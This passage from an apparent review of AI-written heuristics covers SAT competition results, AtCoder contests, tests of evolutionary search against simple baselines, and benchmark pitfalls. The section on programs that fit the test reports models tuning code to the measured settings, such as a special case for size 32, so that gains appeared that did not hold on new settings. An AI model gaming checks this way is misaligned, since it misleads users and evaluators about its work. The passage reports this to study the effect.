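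The winners of the regular prizes were therefore solvers entered without an AI flag. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by the research group in Karlsruhe that develops the solver Mallob, gives their results:

| Track | Winner | Time limit per instance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main, one core | satsuma-iter+kissat | 5,000 seconds | 276 |
| Parallel, 32 cores | mallob-quick | 1,000 seconds | 300 |
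| Cloud, 800 cores | mallob-quick | 200 seconds | 301 |

The main track winner's total of 276 cannot be compared with the previous year's 327 because the instances were different. In the parallel track, Mallob finished well ahead of the runner-up, which solved 282. Mallob was also the only qualified entrant in the cloud track. Its developers state in *Mallob with Cascading Preprocessing in the SAT Competition 2026* (Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti et al., 2026) that no AI tuned the code and no autonomous AI wrote any of it.

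Satsuma, a human-designed tool for symmetry breaking, is part of both the main winner and Mallob. Suppose a formula describes packing items into identical bins. Swapping the contents of two bins gives the same packing, but an ordinary solver may have to rule out both versions separately. Satsuma adds clauses that allow only one of them. The version in Mallob repeats this after simplifying the formula, until it finds no more symmetries or reaches a limit. An earlier combination of Satsuma and Kissat finished outside the top three in 2025, so human designers were improving their solvers during the same period. An evolved solver that beat the 2025 field would have faced stronger opponents a year later.

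The press article *LLM For Algorithm Design，华为联合团队斩获SAT 2026大赛AI赛道冠军* (机器之心, 2026) reports that a joint team from Huawei and Huazhong University of Science and Technology won the award for satisfiable instances in the parallel AI track. The team's agents had improved the code of a whole solver using a store of expert knowledge and earlier attempts. According to the article, an AI-tuned solver could win an award only if it beat the best non-AI solver.

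The published rules contain no such condition. The only similar one applies to the Experimental Track, which is for solvers whose techniques do not yet support proofs. Entries there must outperform one of the top three main-track solvers. The organisers may have added a condition for AI entries later, or the article may have misreported the Experimental Track rule. Much of the article describes Huawei's software platform, and it gives no scores for the winning solver.

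If the condition existed, the award would mean that an AI-tuned solver had beaten every ordinary one on satisfiable instances in the parallel track. That is compatible with the Karlsruhe group's account, which reports that Mallob won on unsatisfiable instances and overall but reports no win on satisfiable ones. Without the condition, the award shows only that the Huawei team had the best AI entry in that category. Either way, the overall winner was developed without AI tuning. Neither account gives the solved counts needed to tell how close the AI entry came.

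Ranking the two kinds of solver separately makes it harder to tell whether AI-written heuristics are better. In 2025 the main ranking included both kinds, and the AI-assisted solver came first. In 2026 readers have to compare scores from two rankings. Since the limits are the same, those scores would be comparable if they came from the same instances, and publishing them side by side would show which kind did better.

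The contest also depends heavily on shared human work. The University of Freiburg reports that Armin Biere received an award at the same conference in July 2026 for open-source solvers that have formed the basis of many winners. Kissat is one of these solvers. AE-Kissat-MAB is a modified Kissat, SATLUTION's starting solvers included several versions of it, and the non-AI winners in the table use it too. So far, the strong AI results in this contest have come from improving a solver that experts had already worked on for years.

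### Heuristic contests on AtCoder

AtCoder, a Japanese site, runs heuristic contests that test a different skill. Each contest sets a new optimisation problem whose best solution nobody knows, and contestants submit programs that must find good solutions within seconds. AtCoder scores the final programs on hidden instances. Short contests last four hours and long ones a week or more.

In July 2025 OpenAI entered an AI system in the heuristic division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo, a ten-hour contest against 12 invited human finalists. It came second to the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, who scored about 9.5 percent more points.

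Sakana AI has entered ordinary contests with ALE-Agent, a system that repeatedly writes, tests and revises programs. In May 2025, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent placed 21st among about 1,000 contestants in a four-hour contest. In December 2025, using GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, it placed first among 804 contestants in another four-hour contest, which involved planning production on machines that can produce more machines. The improvement in rank is consistent with the models' rapid progress over that period, but two contests with different problems and contestants are a small sample.

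These wins were against people who had hours to invent a heuristic for a problem they had never seen, whereas Kissat's developers have had years to work on their solver. AtCoder's contestants are therefore more like the experts who had half an hour per problem in the test on 36 problem types, though the top contestants specialize in this kind of contest and have much more time. An agent can also write and test hundreds of versions while a person works on a few, which is a bigger advantage in a four-hour contest than in a yearly one.

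AtCoder hides the test instances, but the problem statement normally explains how they are randomly generated, so contestants can generate as many of their own as they like. A program that works only on instances generated this way can still win, so a win is evidence that a model can quickly write a good program for a known distribution of instances.

Sakana AI and AtCoder built ALE-Bench, released in June 2025, to test models on this kind of work outside live contests. It consists of 40 problems from past heuristic contests, including routing, scheduling and factory planning. A model receives the problem statement and can run its code in an environment that imitates the contest's, with tools that generate instances and display solutions. It can then revise its program for hours, as a contestant would. ALE-Bench scores the final program on hidden instances and calculates the rank and performance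 rating it would have achieved among the original contestants.

This gives a score that is easier to interpret than a percentage gap from an arbitrary baseline, and 40 problems provide more evidence about a model than one contest does. But the contests are over, and contestants have published their programs and explained their ideas, so a model trained after that may have them in its training data. A model in a live contest has the same general knowledge of heuristics, but nobody has yet written a solution to the problem.

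### Choosing a solver from a contest ranking

A ranking averages over a mix of instances that the organisers chose, and a user's own instances may be quite different. Engineers who verify a chip design, for example, often write a formula that is satisfiable only if the design has a fault. If the design is correct, the solver has to prove that the formula is unsatisfiable. In 2025, CaDiCaL finished outside the overall top three but came first on unsatisfiable instances, solving 161 while the overall winner solved 154. An engineer with mostly correct designs would have had good reason to choose CaDiCaL.

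The contest also does not measure some features that users need. Biere and colleagues point out that Kissat cannot solve formulas incrementally, so it cannot reuse its work when the user adds a few clauses and runs it again. CaDiCaL does have this feature. For a program that solves thousands of closely related formulas, incremental solving may matter more than a place or two in the ranking. AE-Kissat-MAB has the same limitation as Kissat unless its developers added the feature.

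Agents can also adapt a solver to a user's instances without writing new heuristics. In *Agent-Guided Configuration Tuning for SMT Solvers* (2026), agents based on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude changed only the settings of cvc5, a solver for formulas that include arithmetic and other theories as well as true-or-false variables. The tuned settings improved results in several categories and on the benchmarks of two years. Such gains come from better use of strategies that people had already built into the solver.

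At the other extreme, *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) argues for having AI write a new solver from scratch for each workload. These solvers are meant to be specialists, so a contest with instances from dozens of sources would be the wrong test. By contrast, a rule forbade SATLUTION's agents to optimise for specific instances, and their solvers had to handle whatever instances the 2025 contestants submitted.

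## Does the gain come from the search method, the model or the setup?

Most of the gain comes from the model and the setup (the problem formulation, prompt, starting code and score). Showing the model how its earlier programs performed and letting it revise them also helps. The features that differ between evolutionary systems, such as islands, archives and rules for picking parents, added little in most of the controlled comparisons from 2026.

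Finding a good heuristic does not show that a system is good at searching for them. Suppose a model writes a record-breaking program on average once in 500 attempts. Someone who sends it the same request 1,000 times and keeps the best answer has an 86 percent chance of getting such a program. So if a system evolves 1,000 programs and finds one, its developers still don't know whether evolution helped. To find out, they have to compare it with a simpler method that uses the same model, problem statement and budget.

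For a long time, few developers tested what the search loop adds. FunSearch's developers replaced the language model with random edits, which measures only what the model adds. In July 2024, *Understanding the Importance of Evolutionary Search in Automated Heuristic Design* compared four systems on four problems, with nine models and five runs each, and concluded that evolutionary search is important. The models of 2024 were much weaker than today's, though, and a loop has more to correct when the model's single answers are poor.

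### Two baselines with almost no machinery

Gideoni, Risi and Gal tested two very simple methods in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (February 2026). The first, random sampling, sends the same request many times and keeps the best program. The second, sequential sampling, works in batches. In the mathematical tests, each batch had 20 programs, and the prompt for the next batch included three chosen at random from those that ran without errors, along with their scores. After ten batches, the process started again from scratch. Neither method favours high-scoring programs during the search.

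The main comparison was with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from Sakana AI that works much like AlphaEvolve. ShinkaEvolve has tens of adjustable settings, while sequential sampling has three and random sampling has none. All three methods used Google's Gemini 2.5 models.

Both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten combinatorial problems in ALE-Bench LITE, a subset of ALE-Bench, when each method wrote 50 programs per problem. But 50 programs give evolutionary search little chance to build on earlier results. Sakana AI's own contest agent generates about a thousand per problem. Gideoni and colleagues also ran each search only once and repeated only the scoring of the final programs, so luck may have decided some of the ten results.

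They tested the methods with a larger budget on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, spending up to 20 dollars per method and problem. This was enough for ShinkaEvolve to write 500 to 800 programs. Most of these problems are about placing points or choosing numbers, not combinatorial choices.

| Problem | Better is | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Random sampling | Sequential sampling |
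|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
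| Ratio of distances, 16 points | lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles, 11 points | higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Touching spheres, 11 dimensions | higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Packing 26 circles in a square | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, with four wins and two ties. Random sampling did so on four and did worse on the other five, so calling it competitive slightly overstates its results. The baselines were also faster because they can write many programs at the same time. They took one to three hours per problem, while ShinkaEvolve took about ten.

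AlphaEvolve's results are only a reference point, because Google has not published the budget behind them. Twenty dollars was not always enough to match even earlier results, as all three methods fell far short of 592 touching spheres, the record before AlphaEvolve. On that problem, the comparison shows which method is better early on, not which would eventually reach the record.

The biggest weakness of the comparison is that ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, because the runs for each problem cost over 70 dollars in total. A single run can easily rank systems in the wrong order. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, ran three evolutionary systems 40 times each on several tasks. On one task, planning cheap data transfers through a cloud network, EvoX was the worst of the three in an average single run but had the best result when each system kept the best of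 its 40 runs. The count of six out of nine could therefore change with new runs. A careless setup is unlikely to have held ShinkaEvolve back, though. Gideoni did part of the work as an intern at Sakana AI, Robert Lange, the first author of the ShinkaEvolve paper, helped with its runs, and the researchers adjusted its settings because it was not competitive at its defaults.

### Hints and formulations

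ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing 26 circles includes the best known result, 2.635, the name of a suitable optimisation routine, and advice to use circles of different sizes, with larger ones in the middle and smaller ones at the edges. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve three times with these expert hints and three times with a plain description of the problem. It reached its published result in all three runs with the hints, but in only one without them.

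With only six runs, the four successes would favour the hints this strongly about one time in five even if the hints made no difference. The possible effect is still large enough to matter for published comparisons, because developers often copy a rival's score from its paper without checking which prompt produced it. A system with hints can then look more efficient than one without, even if the two search equally well.

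Hints also do not transfer reliably between methods. With ShinkaEvolve's expert prompt, random sampling reached 2.626 and sequential sampling 2.621, both worse than with the plain prompt. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the prompt's writers added advice to correct mistakes that ShinkaEvolve tended to make but the baselines do not. However, random sampling did match ShinkaEvolve's best packing within 1,000 samples when given an exact function for computing the largest possible radii. A fair comparison therefore needs to give every method the same information, and perhaps also to look for the form of it that suits each one.

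The clearest gain came from reformulating the uncertainty inequality, a problem about functions and their Fourier transforms in which the goal is to prove as low a bound as possible on a constant. In the formulation that AlphaEvolve used, the program searches for the coefficients of a sum with four terms. The best earlier bound was 0.3523, and AlphaEvolve and all three methods in the test lowered it to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rescaled the terms to avoid numerical errors and allowed eight of them. With the same 20 dollars, all three methods reached 0.3482, so the new formulation gained about 20 times as much as the search had gained within the old one.

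The same thing has happened with combinatorial problems. Before the search started, people chose a new skeleton for cap sets in FunSearch, designed the method around VRPAgent's code and chose more varied training lists for bin packing.

### The same number of tokens

Giving methods the same budget, whether 50 programs or 20 dollars, can hide large differences in how they spend it. Evolutionary systems put earlier programs into each prompt, so each new program costs more. The strongest test so far measures all spending in tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. In *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) gave each method 600,000 tokens, or about four dollars with Claude Sonnet 4.6, for each of the 40 ALE-Bench problems. They ran each method three times and recorded their predictions before each experiment.

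The table gives the average score on AtCoder's scale for rating contest results. AIDE is an existing agent that builds a tree of drafts and improvements. FlashEvolve is the researchers' own system.

| Method | What it does | Programs tested per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShinkaEvolve, adapted | Evolves an archive of programs | 27 | 1402 |
| Random sampling | Never revises a program | 96 | 1426 |
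| AIDE | Expands the best program in a tree | 47 | 1429 |
| Sequential refinement | Revises one program throughout | 36 | 1458 |
| FlashEvolve | Refines in short attempts, with rules for stopping and restarting | 41 | 1542 |
| Independent refinement | Makes six attempts at a program, then starts afresh | 54 | 1560 |

In independent refinement, the model sees its best and latest programs with their scores and error messages, and tries to improve on them. This method scored 133 points above random sampling and 158 above ShinkaEvolve. OpenEvolve, another open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, scored about 200 points below independent refinement in a separate set of runs.

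Token use explains only part of the evolutionary systems' shortfall. Programs from the archive filled almost half of each ShinkaEvolve prompt, which left tokens for only 27 programs. But with twice the tokens, ShinkaEvolve tested 47 programs, more than FlashEvolve tested with the original budget, and still scored 108 points less. The researchers adapted both systems from their original setups, which may account for some of the shortfall.

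The most worrying result for system designers comes from FlashEvolve. Xu and colleagues designed its rules for building on the best program, abandoning unpromising attempts and trying a different algorithm, but none of these rules measurably improved the score over plain refinement. This finding is more credible because researchers rarely report such results about their own systems.

The advantage of refinement over random sampling is less certain than it appears in the table. FlashEvolve's lead over sampling was too small to distinguish from chance on CO-Bench, which has 36 problem types, and on ten AtCoder contests held after the model was trained. The lead was clear when results from all the benchmarks were pooled, but it was 260 points on the ten ALE-Bench problems the researchers had used while developing FlashEvolve and only 67 on the other 30.

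Changing the model made a larger difference than changing the method. On the same 40 problems, with a slightly more lenient scoring rule, random sampling scored 1431 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 1578 with GPT-5.2 and 1843 with Gemini 3 Flash. Independent refinement scored 1608, 1656 and 1868 with the same models, gains of 177, 78 and 25 points. The runs come from separate batches, and three models are too few to establish a trend, but random sampling with Gemini 3 Flash beat every method that used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

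### Do simpler systems make better use of better models?

If the model matters this much, the best system might be the one that gets the most out of each new model. Zhu and colleagues tested this idea in September 2026 by comparing FunSearch, EoH and ReEvo with their own system, SimpleEvol, which keeps only a single line of attempts. They used ten models, from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5-mini, and ran each combination three times, with 820 heuristics per run. The problems were the travelling salesman problem, solved with a rule that picks one city at a time; delivery routing, solved with an ant colony method; and flow shop scheduling, solved with a guided local search.

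They measured how much hand-built structure a system has with an index:

$$\text{AHI} = M + K + \log_{10}(1+Q)$$

M is the number of components that determine which candidates go to the model, K is the number of different kinds of request, and Q is the average number of requests per run. EoH has two components (the model and the selection from the population), four kinds of request and an average of 828 requests per run, so its index is 2 + 4 + log₁₀(828) ≈ 8.92.

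The second measure is the slope of performance on model ability. A model's ability I(m) is the geometric mean of its scores on four public benchmarks, covering knowledge, instruction following, mathematics and coding, each divided by GPT-4o-mini's score. GPT-4o-mini therefore has an ability of 1, and GPT-5-mini has 2.68. If g is the average gap of the heuristics that a system produces with model m, its performance is

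$$P(m) = \frac{1}{g + \epsilon}$$

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. They then fit a straight line through the ten models:

$$P(m) \approx \alpha\, I(m) + \beta, \qquad \text{ICE} = \alpha$$

ICE stands for intelligence conversion efficiency. In the main results, the systems with less hand-built structure had steeper slopes, and SimpleEvol had the steepest. In the appendix, a fifth system, MCTS-AHD, which organises heuristics in a search tree, fits the same pattern.

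This result depends heavily on the reciprocal in P. Reducing the gap by two points raises P by 1.2 if the gap falls from 14 to 12 percent, but by 4.2 if it falls from 8 to 6 percent. Zhu and colleagues defend this by arguing that progress is harder when the gap is already small. That is reasonable, but it means that a few very good results can determine the slope. They published the average gap for every model, so the same lines can be fitted to the gaps themselves. The last two columns show how many percentage points the gap shrinks for each unit of model ability.

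| System | Index | ICE, salesman | ICE, deliveries | Points of gap, salesman | Points of gap, deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleEvol | 6.00 | 2.19 | 6.21 | 2.33 | 1.19 |
| FunSearch | 6.92 | 1.82 | 5.44 | 2.21 | 1.72 |
| EoH | 8.92 | 1.51 | 3.66 | 2.29 | 1.14 |
| ReEvo | 9.11 | 0.82 | 2.08 | 1.32 | 0.28 |
| MCTS-AHD | 10.22 | 0.75 | 1.54 | 1.12 | 0.26 |

With raw gaps, SimpleEvol, FunSearch and EoH are nearly tied on the travelling salesman problem, and FunSearch has the steepest slope on deliveries. ReEvo and MCTS-AHD still have the flattest slopes on both. Part of the pattern therefore remains, but the index does not explain it well, because EoH and ReEvo have almost the same index and very different slopes.

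Much of the slope also comes from a single model, GPT-5-mini. Without it, SimpleEvol's ICE on the travelling salesman problem falls from 2.19 to 0.61 and FunSearch's from 1.82 to 0.60. Zhu and colleagues did test leaving out one model at a time, but they report the average over all ten cases, which hides the effect of removing GPT-5-mini. Among the other nine models, benchmark ability predicts the result poorly. For example, with SimpleEvol, DeepSeek-V3 produced worse travelling salesman rules than the much weaker GPT-4o-mini.

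A steep slope isn't necessarily better for a user either. FunSearch has a steeper slope than MCTS-AHD partly because it did worse with the weakest model, where its delivery routes had a gap of 7.76 percent, against 4.61 percent for MCTS-AHD. MCTS-AHD, the most elaborate of the five systems, had the smallest average gap on deliveries over the ten models, 4.84 percent against 5.08 percent for SimpleEvol.

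Four or five systems are also too few to establish a general rule about structure. SimpleEvol's developers built it to embody the hypothesis they were testing, and they also chose the index, though the relationship stayed negative under all 216 weightings they tried for the index's three terms. FunSearch was at a disadvantage because its developers designed it for about a million samples, not 820.

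The results suggest that a simple system can keep up with elaborate ones and benefit from a better model. With GPT-5-mini, SimpleEvol had the smallest average gap of the five systems on both routing problems. On the travelling salesman problem, SimpleEvol's gap fell from 13.9 percent with GPT-4o-mini to 6.9 percent with GPT-5-mini, while the gaps of all five systems with GPT-5-mini ranged only from 6.9 to 10.1 percent.

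Even a simple system's results depend on details that people choose. SimpleEvol summarises its history after every five attempts. In a test with GPT-4.1-nano on 50 cities, summarising after every ten attempts instead raised the gap from 10.0 to 12.9 percent. This increase of 2.9 percentage points is larger than SimpleEvol's lead over any of the other four systems with the same model and problem size.

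Stronger models tended to produce worse results on Taillard's standard flow shop instances, which differ from the training instances used in the search. This was true of all four systems in the main comparison. With SimpleEvol, for example, the gap was 0.29 percent with GPT-4o-mini and 1.12 percent with the much stronger Qwen3-235B-Thinking. Zhu and colleagues suggest that stronger models exploit patterns in the training instances that the benchmark lacks. If so, the choice of training instances becomes more important as models improve.

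### Where elaborate search still helps

Evolution has its clearest advantage on problems where a good program can be improved many times in a row. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compares three evolutionary systems with random sampling on five tasks, using GPT-5-mini. Evolving a program took about six times as many tokens as sampling one, so sampling got about six times as many attempts for the same tokens. Evolution's lead was 5 percent or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of system and task. The other three, with leads of 23 to 28 percent, were all on Heilbronn's problem, which is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible.

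However, a lead of 5 percent or less can separate a mediocre program from a record. On the circle packing problem, evolution led by up to 4 percent, roughly the difference between 2.53 and 2.63, while the records differ only in the third decimal place. In delivery routing, VRPAgent's whole lead over SISRs, a strong baseline, was 0.1 to 0.2 percent.

In this study, sampling had almost stopped improving on most tasks by the end of the budget, while evolution was still improving, so a larger budget would probably have widened the gap. Evolution's lead also depended on the model. On the data transfer task, its lead was 53 to 59 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash but 5 percent or less with GPT-5-mini. Oved and colleagues therefore conclude that neither the task nor the model alone determines how much search helps.

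Evolution can also do better when each method writes only a small number of programs. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) describes using Claude Haiku 4.5 to search for rules that divide a mobile network's radio capacity among services. Each method could write 64 programs in each of ten runs. Three versions of evolution kept improving throughout, while repeated prompting gained little after the first few programs. The comparison counts programs, not tokens, so evolution probably used more tokens. It also did not include plain refinement, so it does not show whether feedback alone would have been enough.

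The evidence for very large budgets is mixed. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Sakana AI's ALE-Agent scored 1879 on ALE-Bench LITE at about 100 dollars per problem, while a cheaper version scored 1264 at 11 dollars, but the two versions differ in design as well as budget. Xu and colleagues tripled the token budget for FlashEvolve and for a version without its stopping and restarting rules. FlashEvolve gained 115 points and the other version gained 96, so most of the benefit came from more refinement. Gideoni and colleagues point to later work by Tsoukalas and colleagues, in which a very simple system was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding formal proofs in experiments that cost hundreds of dollars each.

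One result does suggest that the design of the search can matter a great deal. Xu and colleagues list the published scores of two versions of AIDE on ALE-Bench LITE, both using Gemini 3 Flash with a limit of five dollars per problem. The original scored 1536. After a stronger model rewrote the agent over 85 rounds, it scored 1790. Neither FlashEvolve nor independent refinement came close to 1790 with the same model and limit. The five dollars don't include the cost of the 85 rounds, but a company could spread that cost over many problems. Perhaps there are much better search methods than the ones people have designed so far.

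According to *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026), about 30 percent of the lines that evolutionary coding agents add are identical to lines they deleted earlier. This share grew over time in 118 of 121 runs. A system that kept track of the lines it deleted could use those tokens to try something new.

In theory, elaborate search has the strongest case when testing a program takes far more compute than writing it, because a longer prompt then adds little to the total and random sampling wastes long tests on poor programs. Gideoni and colleagues came closest to testing this with ten machine-learning competitions, in which each method had 24 hours on one graphics processor. Random sampling matched or beat AIDE on only two of the ten, but sequential sampling did so on six. Learning from earlier programs therefore seems to matter when tests are slow, but a simple method can do it.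 None of these comparisons covers a search whose tests take as much compute as SATLUTION's, so they don't show how much its rules and repeated cycles contributed to its result.

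## How can a benchmark comparison show a gain that is not real?

A search that keeps the highest-scoring program tends to keep a lucky one, so the winner's score usually overstates its quality. A comparison can also mislead because the baseline was badly set up, the programs had unequal running time, or the researchers chose the measure after seeing the results. These problems can arise without dishonesty, and they existed before language models. But a model can write thousands of candidates in a day, which makes lucky winners a much bigger problem than when people wrote heuristics by hand.

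### The best of many noisy scores

A heuristic's score on 20 lists is an estimate of its average on all lists of that kind. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true average.

Suppose a search generates 1,000 candidate heuristics that are all exactly as good as the baseline, and each score has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the best score will be 3.24 standard errors too high on average. The winner will then look about 1.6 points better than the baseline, although it is no better.

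| Equally good candidates | Average error of the best score, in standard errors | In points, if the standard error is 0.5 | In points, with 100 times as many instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 0.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 2.43 | 0.24 |

The false lead grows slowly with the number of candidates, and going from a thousand to a million adds 0.8 points. It shrinks with the square root of the number of instances, so using a hundred times as many instances makes it a tenth as large.

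The independence assumption makes these figures too high for most real searches. Candidates usually run on the same instances, and many are variants of one another, so a list that is easy for one is easy for most. That shared part of the error does not help any candidate win. If the errors have correlation ρ, the factor for K candidates is κ_K (the second column of the table) and the standard error is σ, the false lead over the average candidate is

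$$\kappa_K\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.75, the 1.6 points become 0.8.

In practice some candidates really are better than others, and the winner is partly good and partly lucky. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, worked out how much of each to expect. If the candidates' true quality varies with standard deviation s, and the part of the error that differs between them has standard deviation e, the real share of the winner's lead over the average candidate is

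$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}$$

When the two are equal, half the lead is real. Hu and Tang tested this on language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version if it scores better. With 16 test questions, the real lead was between 1 and 51 percent of the measured one, depending on the model and task. The main runs reused the same questions throughout, and their final scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256.

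The remedy is a held-out test. The winner's luck does not carry over to new instances, so a candidate that is no better than the baseline will have an average lead of zero. But the new score also has random error. With a standard error of 0.5, a useless heuristic can look a point better or worse, so the held-out set has to be large too. Hu and Tang found that 64 fresh questions removed the average bias, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

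A held-out set also loses its value if researchers use it to choose among candidates. If someone scores ten equally good finalists on it and reports the best one, the reported score again includes about 0.8 points of luck. Automated research systems can make this mistake without anyone noticing. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) gave one such system, The AI Scientist v2, sets of five finished experiments to choose from. When the test scores agreed with the training and validation scores, the system never chose the worst experiment. When the researchers reversed the test scores, it chose the experiment with the worst training and validation scores 49 percent of the time, because that experiment now had the best test score.

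The effect also appears when models design optimisation methods. In *The LLM Proposes, the Benchmark Disposes*, Xu, Zhong and Yu (2026) had a model write 200 optimisers per run for continuous functions and kept the best one from each run. On a scale from 0 to 1, the winners scored about 0.03 higher in training than on independent tests, where typical scores were between 0.5 and 0.6.

### Searched designs against a simple vote

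Gideoni and colleagues found a larger effect in an experiment on scaffolds, which are programs that call a language model several times and combine its answers. They ran searches for a scaffold that would help GPT-4.1-nano solve problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Each search scored its scaffolds on the 30 questions from 2024, with each question asked three times, and kept the best. They then tested the winners on the 2025 questions.

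One study compared three searches for scaffolds (ADAS, ShinkaEvolve and random sampling) with a majority vote, which needs no search. The vote asks the model the same question five or ten times and takes the most common answer. The scaffolds found by search scored more than 10 points lower on the test than on validation. The majority vote dropped about 5 points, probably because the 2025 questions were harder, and it beat all the scaffolds found by search on the test.

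The selection effect is about the right size to explain the difference. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the random variation in a score to 0.5 points would take more than 60 repetitions of each question, so with three repetitions the variation is at least 2.2 points. Random sampling tried 50 scaffolds. If all 50 were equally good, the highest score would still be about 2.25 × 2.2 ≈ 5 points too high.

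Repeating every evaluation 20 times would be expensive, so Gideoni and colleagues recommend a cascade, which scores every candidate on a small test and then scores the best 20 percent again with more repetitions. They estimate that this costs half as much as running the larger test on every candidate. Random sampling combined with a cascade and a selection rule that compares whole distributions of scores found a scaffold about as good as the ten-answer vote.

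Scores for combinatorial heuristics are usually less noisy than scores for scaffolds, because running the same program on the same instance often gives the same result. On the ALE-Bench problems, Gideoni and colleagues judged the variation small enough to do without a cascade. Scores still vary between instances, and repeating a run on the same instances does not reduce that variation.

### Programs that fit the pattern of the test

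Adding instances to a benchmark helps only if they differ in properties that affect the heuristics' performance. Thousands of lists with no item below 20 would still have favoured FunSearch's c12, which depends on that minimum.

In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) measured how often false gains appear when models speed up programs for graphics processors. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 revised each program repeatedly, and a new version replaced the old one only if it scored better on a few settings. Gallego then ran the final program on one setting that the search had not used. Of the 53 programs that beat their starting version by at least 5 percent, 16 lost that lead on the new setting.

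Nine of the 16 programs had been tuned for the particular settings in the test. For example, GPT-5.5's program for a three-dimensional Fourier transform checked whether the size was 32 and, if so, used a fast method. It was almost three times as fast as the original on the measured settings, but ran at 23 percent of the original speed on the new setting. Such tuning can be hard to spot in the code. Opus 4.7 rewrote a shared subroutine without any check on the setting, and the program became twice as fast in the measured mode and three times slower in another.

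Of the other seven programs, two gave wrong answers on the new setting, three used a strategy that suited only the measured data, and two had no room to improve because the hardware was already at its limit. Several of the 16 ran within a few percent of the original speed, so timing noise may explain some of them. The other 37 programs kept their gains.

Many standard test functions have their lowest point at the centre of the search area, so an optimiser that drifts towards the centre looks excellent. To test this effect, Xu, Zhong and Yu ran the same search for optimisers 20 times on such functions and 20 times on versions whose lowest point moved to a random place for every run. In ten dimensions, 5 of the 20 final optimisers from the first group relied on the centre, and none from the second group did.

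This flaw is not specific to language models, and it is apparently more common in human-designed optimisers. Using the same check in five dimensions, Xu, Zhong and Yu flagged about 2 percent of 312 published model-written optimisers and 46 percent of 325 human-designed ones. The comparison favours the model-written group, because most of its optimisers were the best found in a search, while the human-designed ones came from software libraries with default settings.

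The remedy is to randomise any feature that a program could exploit without solving the problem better. For packing, that would include the capacity and the smallest item size, unless the user's own items have a fixed minimum size.

### Baselines below their best

Developers naturally spend more effort on their own method than on its rivals. In *Testing Heuristics*, the operations researcher Hooker (1995) asked how much one would have to tune a competitor's code to match the tuning of one's own, and saw no prospect of an answer. Comparing methods at their default settings doesn't solve this, because developers choose defaults that do well on the current benchmarks.

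One common mistake is to run a strong solver only in its slow mode, which makes a neural network that plans a route in seconds look faster. Feng and colleagues ran the travelling salesman solver LKH-3 in a fast mode on three standard instances with 1,002 to 2,392 cities. It took 0.2 to 0.4 seconds and produced routes at most 0.7 percent longer than the best known. Three neural methods took 3 to 38 seconds and produced routes 0.8 to 28 percent longer than the best known.

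The time given to the baseline can reverse a conclusion. *An Amortized Efficiency Threshold for Comparing Neural and Heuristic Solvers* (2026) compares the energy use of neural networks with that of HGS, a heuristic solver, on delivery problems with 50 and 100 customers. When HGS ran for 10 seconds per instance, several networks saved enough energy to offset the energy used to train them. But shorter HGS runs also met the required quality, a gap of at most 5 percent, and used less energy than any network that met it.

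A comparison can also mislead when the baseline is a poor implementation of a well-known method. Xu, Zhong and Yu tested two public software libraries' versions of the Grey Wolf Optimizer, a popular human-designed method, on the same simple function. One version ended with an error of 0.001 and the other with 6,500. A new method could easily beat the second version and still be much worse than the first.

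The usual remedy comes from Barr, Golden and colleagues (1995), in *Designing and Reporting on Computational Experiments with Heuristic Methods*. They advise developers to obtain the best competing code and run it on the same machine, instead of copying results from papers. If no competitor exists, they suggest using a general method or a simple rule as the baseline. A fair comparison for a model-written heuristic would also allow the baseline a set amount of tuning on the same training instances.

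This bias can also work against new methods. Hooker points out that a new program often has to compete with commercial code refined over decades, so a promising idea can be dropped after losing its first comparison.

### Unequal time, memory and machines

Suppose two programs run the same local search for short routes, one in Python and the other in C++, and the C++ version tries 50 times as many changes per second. In a ten-second test, the C++ program will usually find shorter routes. A language model that writes C++ can therefore beat a Python baseline without any new idea, and a good idea written in Python can lose to an old one written in C++.

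Heuristics can also run past their time limits. *A comprehensive benchmark of an Ising machine on the Max-Cut problem* (2025) tests special-purpose hardware on the problem of splitting a network into two parts so that the links between them have the largest total weight. The human-designed heuristics used as baselines often ran past their limits, which gave them an advantage. Earlier work with these heuristics had not reported the overruns.

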